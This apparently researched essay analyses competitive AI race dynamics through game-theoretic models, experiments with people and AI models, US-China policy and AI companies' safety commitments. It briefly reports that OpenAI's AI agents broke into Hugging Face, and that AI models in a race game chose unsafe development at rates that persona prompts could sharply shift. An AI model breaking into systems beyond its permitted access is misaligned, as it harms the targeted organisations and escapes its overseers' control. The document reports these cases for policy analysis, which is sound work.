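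It is less clear whether teams should know everyone's capabilities or only their own. With five teams and a wide range of capabilities, the risk is 22% if capabilities are public and 1% if they are private. When they are public, the leader cuts corners whenever a rival is close. When they are private, a careless team can win only if all the teams are weak, which is much less likely. If the range is narrow, making capabilities public is slightly safer.

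AI companies are somewhere between these cases. They can use benchmarks to judge roughly how good their rivals' released models are, but they can't test the models their rivals have yet to release.

### When luck decides

In the original model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Research is rarely so predictable, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the race's "decisiveness". A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

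Luck generally makes a race safer, because giving up some safety improves a state's odds of winning only slightly. Luck also changes how information about capabilities affects safety. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At lower values, two states that discover they are evenly matched have less to gain from giving up safety, and states that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. The warning against sharing information about capabilities therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead would decide.

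Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster, for instance because both run dangerous tests. This seems closer to AI, where several companies release powerful systems. Each state is less careful in these races, because some of the benefit of its precautions comes when its rival wins, and it values that outcome less. When enmity is 0.9 and states don't know their capabilities, safety can be up to 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count.

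Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with historical cases, which are suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American officials could predict quite accurately how long a bomb would take. They spent far more on building one and pressed ahead despite fears about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a rise in decisiveness. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so a rise in enmity could also explain the change.

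In a second case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. The United States rushed to catch up, and by the time it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This is better evidence that fear of being behind speeds up a race than that it lowers safety. It also shows that the fear can be mistaken, and here better information would have slowed the race.

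### When waiting teaches something

Developers can also become safer by waiting until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, each with one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology. In every period, each state chooses to deploy the technology or wait and has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. At the top level, deployment is completely safe.

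In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, whereas in the original model a close race is the most dangerous kind. Two states that are level at the middle stage can both use the weaker, better-understood version. A state that has fallen behind can compete only with a version it barely understands. If it badly wants to avoid losing and that version has a decent chance of working, it will take the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is far enough behind to need a shortcut but close enough for it to work. The leader may then deploy early as well, partly to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. But if the trailing state has almost no chance, it gives up, and the race becomes fairly safe.

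The two models give different results because their assumptions about the trailing side differ. In the original model, the trailing side can cause a disaster only by overtaking the leader. In the newer one, it can deploy, and perhaps win or cause a disaster, while it still knows less than the leader. The second assumption seems more realistic for AI if a system that isn't the best in the world can still be catastrophic. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, a large lead makes disaster less likely, as in the original model.

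Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, the enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk, because both states would then deploy. Further improvements would reduce the risk again. At higher levels of enmity, states are more willing to use dangerous versions anyway, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce the total risk.

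When the model has more than one equilibrium, these results describe the least dangerous one, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one. The results also give safety researchers a reason to consider the size and timing of an advance, not just its direction.

### Dividing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of competition from the danger that more competitors might create simply by bringing more money and computers. In its model, each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes the company more likely to reach AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to cause doom but delays it. When more companies share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

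Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The cancellation effect can make that rational, since a company faces the danger whoever builds AGI. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a company, doom is worth −100, and whoever builds AGI has a 12% chance of causing doom. Building it is worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100, or −3.2, but letting a rival build it is worth −12.

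Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. But whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical market size, so the same policy on computing power could make AGI safer or more dangerous.

A race can also involve other causes of risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) splits the incentive to race into discounting of the future, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. A company that seems to be racing may therefore be acting partly out of short-termism or disregard for outsiders, which would remain even if it had no rivals. In other models, companies can watch each other and stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, lets two firms pause or race at any moment, which changes how likely they are to show restraint.

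### How people play

All these models assume that players calculate their best moves. To find out what people do, researchers have used a simpler game, which The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019). A race lasts several rounds, and in each round a player chooses Safe or Unsafe. Unsafe development is faster and avoids the cost of developing safely, but the player may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The setback doesn't hurt the rival.

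In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a version of this game online for money. Each participant ran a company racing against one rival. A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two shared the prize if they were level.

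Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out its earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe. If it had always done so, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, each company has a clear incentive to race. If both always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one instead chooses Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize and runs only a 10% risk of a setback, so it can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points.

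Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%, although the researchers had expected more caution at 90%. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, predicted almost nothing about how they played, which also went against the researchers' expectations.

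They later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, where the rate was higher, at 64%. That comparison is weak because the new participants joined months later and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. Once the analysis accounted for such differences, the maximum risk had no clear effect on later choices.

After seeing that their predictions had failed, the researchers ran exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the simpler models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

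The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two most detailed models, players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, it was not significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again than those behind.

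Even the finding about rivals is uncertain. In the type of analysis the researchers planned in advance, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). It is also a correlation. A rival's last move may be a response to the player's earlier moves, so the data can't show how much one Unsafe move causes the next.

Fernández Domingos and Han then tried to explain the results with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Some of its players always choose the same action, while others copy their rival's last move. When the pressure towards successful strategies is fairly strong, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and hardly any at 90%. Real players' behaviour changed much less across these risk levels. The model fit better when the researchers made that pressure very weak and added more random behaviour.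 The theory may describe some of the incentives correctly, but other factors drove most of what people did in this game.

### How AI models play

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to help with their work, and researchers sometimes use them as stand-ins for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often some of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

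| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. When the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash went from always choosing Unsafe to choosing it 54% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing it to almost never. GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time throughout. Repeated runs of a single model tended to be alike, whereas people differed widely from one another.

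A low rate of Unsafe choices doesn't mean that a model is cautious by nature. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company using such a model to plan its strategy could get reckless or careful advice by changing a sentence in the model's instructions.

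It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly for only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those that required calculating expected payoffs. Larger models may well do better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't prove that a model kept track of the race.

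Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which bear on the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. This is very weak evidence against the prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs.

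### From players to companies

These experiments often address questions that matter for companies, but their design doesn't closely match companies' circumstances. The most serious problem is that every participant had a rival. Unsafe choices paid more in every round, apart from any prize for winning, so some people would probably have made them while playing alone. Without a comparison group that had no rival, or one with a smaller prize, nobody can tell how much of the 56% was due to competition. The original model predicts that a bigger gap between winning and losing makes people less careful, and a simple experiment could test this by varying the size of the prize.

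Also, a player's setback in the experiments hurt only that player, while a careless company that caused a real catastrophe would harm its rivals and everyone else. That could make companies less careful than the participants were, because they would bear only part of the harm. But it could also make them more careful if they believed their rivals would hold back too, as in the assurance game. And a company that feared a rival's carelessness might hurry to finish first. The experiments can't show which of these effects would be strongest.

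The experiment differed from a race between AI companies in other ways. The participants were anonymous strangers who could earn a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session. They saw every move their rival made but couldn't talk to each other, and no regulator was watching. AI companies have lawyers, investors and reputations, and they often don't know what their rivals are doing. Evidence about how companies behave has to come mainly from their own decisions.

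In the experiment with people, those who chose riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often. This makes it less plausible that unsafe development is mainly the work of people who enjoy taking risks, so replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might do less than its supporters hope. The tendency to copy a rival's last move, if it is real, would matter more. It would mean that a company's precautions depend partly on what it sees its rivals doing, so one company's visible restraint or shortcuts could lead others to do the same.

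## Whether rivals could agree to stop or slow down

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how the danger of going further compares with the profit.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) turns that comparison into a rule. In its model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

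If one firm has already stopped, the other should stop once the hazard rate reaches the rate at which progress raises its own profit. For example, if another year of progress would raise all its future profits by 20%, a hazard rate of 20% a year would cancel the gain.

### Two hazard rates, two games

Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 15% a year, and both firms discount the future at 10%. To keep things simple, suppose also that each firm must choose between stopping today and never stopping. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these values for one of the firms, measured in years of its current profit:

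| | Hazard rate of 15% a year | Hazard rate of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop | 10 | 10 |
| Only the rival stops | 20 | 5 |
| Neither stops | 5 | 2.9 |
| Only this firm stops | 2.5 | 1.8 |

At a hazard rate of 15%, the firm is in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better to continue whether its rival stops (20 against 10) or continues (5 against 2.5). At 30%, it is in an assurance game, because it does better to stop if its rival stops (10 against 5) and to continue if its rival continues (2.9 against 1.8). In that game, stopping is the better choice if the firm thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to stop.

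The game changes at a hazard rate of 20%, which equals the firm's own gain from progress. Another boundary is at 5%, the 20% gain minus the 15% loss. Below 5%, both firms earn more by racing than by stopping together, so they have no reason to agree to stop, although the rest of the world might want them to.

Some heads of AI companies have said that they would pause if all their rivals did. They would mean it in an assurance game, where each company does best if everyone pauses. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by continuing while its rivals pause, so its head would have a reason to say the same thing and then carry on.

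### Why visibility caps the race

The hazard rate may start low and rise as the technology advances. If each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, the race in this example ends when the hazard rate reaches 20% a year. From then on, each firm would want to stop if its rival did, so either can stop knowing that the other will see it and follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race doesn't continue past this point in any equilibrium, and they say the argument extends to more than two firms. In other versions of their model, the race can end earlier, but never before a firm with no serious competitor would stop.

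This ceiling is higher than is best even for the firms themselves. Each firm counts the 20% it gains from its own progress but ignores the 15% it takes from its rival. If they could make a binding agreement, they would stop when the hazard rate reached 5%. They also ignore the harm to everyone else, because a disaster in the model costs them only their profits. The ceiling rises with the profits at stake. If progress raised a firm's profit at a rate of 100% a year, the race would continue until the hazard rate was also 100% a year, which leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding a disaster over the next year.

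Even this ceiling can fail if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to a disaster until the rival notices and stops too. With a hazard rate of 30%, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if noticing takes longer than about twelve years on average. If it takes less time, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. They may therefore overshoot the ceiling while they wait, though not by much if they notice quickly.

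### Why faster news can make things worse

In the model so far, each firm is certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it sees. They define trust as the probability that the rival is rational.

Two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With a hazard rate of 30% and an average detection time of five years, the outcome depends on the level of trust. Below 29% trust, both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. Between 29% and 48%, they may stop together or race until disaster, but neither will stop first. Above 48%, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks that its rival would otherwise hold out. Racing until disaster then becomes unlikely between two rational firms, with a probability of at most about 5% at 80% trust.

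Better monitoring might seem certain to help, but it doesn't always. The next table keeps trust at 30% and changes only the detection time.

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Five years | Stopping on an agreed date, or racing forever |
| Three years | Racing forever |
| One year | A firm will stop first; rational firms race forever with a probability of at most about one in three |

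An agreed date for stopping works only if it is risky enough to wait and check that a rival has stopped. When checking takes five years, a firm that keeps going until it sees proof runs a large risk of disaster, so it may prefer to stop on the date and hope its rival does too. When checking takes three years, each firm would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. When it takes one year, it is safe enough to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

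The exact times come from invented numbers, but Fudenberg and Koh find the same reversal in their own example, at a trust level of about 8%. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would have strengthened.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Few people expect AI companies to stop forever. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can choose any speed and change it at any time. The model includes a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, which rises steadily. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

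Keep the same profit figures, and suppose that the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed and that the hazard rate is constant whenever a firm is above it. The results fall into three regions:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing only |
| 2.5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

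Both boundaries come from the profit that firms give up by pacing, which halves their speed. If both firms pace, each loses half of the 5% a year by which its profits would otherwise grow, so pacing isn't worth it to them when the danger is below 2.5% a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of 20%, or 10% a year. When the danger is above 10% a year, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

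In the middle region, firms can keep each other to the agreed pace by threatening to race if either speeds up. But if each expects the other to race, both will race, even though both would prefer the agreed pace. Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't threaten to race in this way, because a firm that stops can't restart.

An agreement to pause that would have worked early may fail later. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, pausing means giving up a lot of growth while the danger continues, so the firms keep racing.

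### What rivals cannot see

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Axios, the model was more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released less than a week earlier.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that secrecy about unreleased models makes pacing harder. If rivals can see a model only after its release, a firm can race in secret until then. By the time they find out, it has a lead that they can't remove by racing in return. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with the delay before detection.

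The greater the danger, the longer firms can hide their progress before an agreement to pace development breaks down. In the worked case, with a hazard rate of 3% a year, the limit is about 11 months. At 5% it is almost five years, and at 10% or more there is no limit. Where pacing holds only if the delay is short enough, firms could therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their internal models, since each would then have less reason to suspect the other.

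### Restraint depends on fear

These results imply that firms that care only about their own profits will not hold back unless they believe the risk is high. The lower bound of Hubinger's estimate, a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, is a hazard rate of about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is below every boundary in the worked case, so a firm could accept the estimate and still race. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the firms would be more careful if they also counted the harm to outsiders.

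Safety research can therefore help or hinder pacing. If it makes the threshold rise faster, firms lose less by pacing and can sustain it more easily. If the threshold rises at 80% of top speed instead of half, the boundaries fall from 2.5% to 1% and from 10% to 4%. But if research makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous, or merely convinces firms that it is, they have less reason to hold back.

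Firms can also mistake a rival's optimism for bad faith. A firm that sincerely believes the hazard rate is 1% will keep racing even if its rival stops, and the rival can't easily tell it apart from the "crazy" type. To build trust, firms may have to agree on how dangerous AI is as well as on each other's intentions.

Even when the risk is high, firms may not stop if that risk would continue after everyone had stopped. This could happen if existing AI systems were already dangerous to run, because stopping would prevent only the additional danger from further progress. Suppose each year of progress permanently adds 3 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate. In the worked case, firms would stop if the existing rate was 2%, but carry on if it was 10%. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect.

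### Whether China would stop

Governments face the same problem of trust. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. His first claim is about how likely China is to stop, and his second is about how bad it would be to lose.

The worked case shows roughly how much these claims matter. Suppose that falling behind is as bad as a disaster, so that stopping alone is worth 0 instead of 1.8. At a hazard rate of 30%, a country would still do better to stop if it thought there was more than a 36% chance that its rival would stop too. At 15%, it would do better to continue even if it was certain that its rival would stop. So two people who agree about China may still disagree about pausing because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

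Other writers doubt that China is in a race to superintelligence, or think that talk of a race is helping to create one. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Katja Grace argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is not an arms race, because humanity as a whole could lose.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no obvious attempt in China's public words or actions to reach superintelligence first. They note that the United States has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated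 actors".

Some of those promoting the story of a race with China stand to gain from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how AI companies responded when the US government asked for advice on AI policy. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. This is a reason to be suspicious of the companies' claims about China, but it doesn't prove them false.

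Abiri also finds plenty of competitive language from Beijing. In 2018, President Xi Jinping told officials that China must occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies. In 2023, China dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, although it kept strict rules on content. Abiri warns that outsiders must guess China's intentions from public statements and rule changes, because its government makes decisions in private. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

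These findings are compatible, because a country can compete hard to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence. But the best reply to the sceptics is that a country that isn't racing might still refuse to stop. According to Abiri, China has warned against any international framework that might contain its progress in AI. The United States has rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore it.

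The sceptics' best answer is that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues fear that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to start if American leaders keep saying that a race is under way. This could happen in Fudenberg and Koh's middle zone of trust, where both stopping and racing are equilibria and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. At very low levels of trust, though, more conciliatory language alone wouldn't change the outcome.

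### Whether a lead buys safety

Some people want the United States to race because they accept that AI is dangerous. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the country use some of that lead for safety work at the critical moment, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since the leader in that model can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

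Abiri doubts that a lead would last. In January 2024, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. By February 2025, the gap was 1.7%, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. But these figures are nearly two years old, and they cover only released models, so a country could have a much larger lead in unreleased systems.

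A short lead might also allow a pause without any agreement. A country six months ahead could take the kind of brief pause that Bostrom favours without falling behind.

But the leader would have to choose to use its lead this way. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. A government that puts staying ahead first is unlikely to give up six months of its lead. They add that a rival might go to war to prevent a decisive American advantage, though they think there are good reasons to doubt this while superintelligence remains theoretical.

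Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research, which requires much less trust. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them. Similar sharing could reduce the danger from AI even if neither country slowed down, as long as it didn't lead them to take greater risks.

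Direct talks have begun as well. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the two leaders' agreed name for AI in general.) After they met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These agreements are evidence that China will agree to some AI safety measures. They are much weaker evidence that either country would slow down, because talking, reporting incidents and keeping humans involved in military decisions are far smaller sacrifices than giving up a lead.

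## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but did not release it. According to a 2024 profile in *Time*, the company wanted to test it further and feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

Nobody can observe the same company with and without rivals. This case is about the closest comparison on record, but it is still a poor one, because the extra months gave Anthropic time for more tests and ChatGPT's success showed how many people wanted such a product.

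### Hurried tests and late documents

OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported staff complaints that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card, which describes a model's safety tests. Google said the release was experimental.

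Rivalry is the obvious explanation for the GPT-4o launch, because OpenAI would have lost little by testing for a few more weeks if Google had not been about to hold its own event. The other cases are less clear. A company can shorten testing because it has better tools. The Decoder, which mentions the reports of shortened reviews, also describes OpenAI's plan to rely on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Staff may also have sincerely believed that a model only slightly better than the last one needed less checking. A late model card leaves outsiders without information for a few weeks, but it doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

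How these stories become public also distorts the picture. Outsiders usually learn of hurried tests because an employee talks to a journalist, but they learn of restraint mostly from the company's own announcements. If a company quietly postponed a launch for two months because of a worrying test, they might never hear of it. The known cases therefore show that companies sometimes rush, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

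### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision about its rivals' behaviour to its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities that the company tests for and the safeguards it requires. "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards," OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements."

The company attached four conditions. It would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI (Fortune, 2025).

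One reasonable argument for the clause is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add little danger. This is a version of the cancellation effect, in which a danger that exists anyway drops out of the decision. The argument's weakness is that OpenAI would measure the extra risk against a world in which the careless rival had already released its model. If every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one, and each could truthfully claim that its own change had made little difference.

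The clause might also discourage rivals from being careless. In the first prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company that cuts corners earns 7 if its rival stays careful but only 5 if the rival cuts corners too. A believable warning that OpenAI will do the same therefore makes cutting corners less tempting. But the warning works only if rivals care how OpenAI responds, and a rival that becomes more careful gains nothing from the clause.

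In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The public will find out if the company ever uses the clause and follows its conditions, but will have a much harder time learning whether the clause has already weakened internal arguments for a safeguard that no competitor has.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The policy made no exception for competition from rivals.

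On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with two lists. The first contains the precautions it plans to take whatever others do, and the second contains more ambitious precautions it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second set of precautions, in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blames a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

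Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So the company dropped its promise because of a race it expected, without claiming that keeping the promise had already put it at a disadvantage. An executive told *Time*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member compared the old approach to tying themselves to the mast. Odysseus had his sailors do this to him because he knew he would want to get loose when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, so it does little good if the company can withdraw it shortly before a pause becomes expensive.

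Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have less to do with competitors. Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also found governments more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety.

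Some of the safeguards were also more than any one company could achieve alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to pause for years if it needed such a safeguard. Even without competitors, it might have refused to do that, if its investors wanted a return or its executives thought the benefits of AI were worth the risk. Rivalry is therefore only part of the explanation for the change, and uncertainty about the danger also mattered.

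The new policy does include some promises to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing. These promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, such as those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has a significant lead |
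| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In an April revision, Anthropic clarified that it may consider a pause in situations the table doesn't cover, but it promises no more than that.

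The first row is useful evidence because it gives Anthropic's own answer to the no-rivals test, which is that it would wait if it had a clear lead. Nobody may ever be able to check this, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has such a lead.

### Companies ask for a common brake

Semafor reported that around the time of the February change, Amodei and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis both suggested that no company could slow down by itself unless regulators got involved. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

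Employees followed with a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI capabilities may soon advance too fast for people to understand or control the systems. It says every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

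By 29 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. By September, it had 1,386 signatures. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start his own company, added that pacing would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

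OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an objection the same day. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), he argued that predictions of doom and centralised control were the greater danger. Zuckerberg and Meta's chief scientist evidently disagree about the risk, so it would be a mistake to attribute Meta's conduct to competitive pressure alone.

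The petition is some evidence that its backers go ahead because of their rivals rather than because they think the gamble is worth taking in itself. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would support it too, so the signatures don't show whether these companies would keep to an agreement that nobody enforced. Signing also committed the companies to very little, since the tools for pacing the industry don't exist yet.

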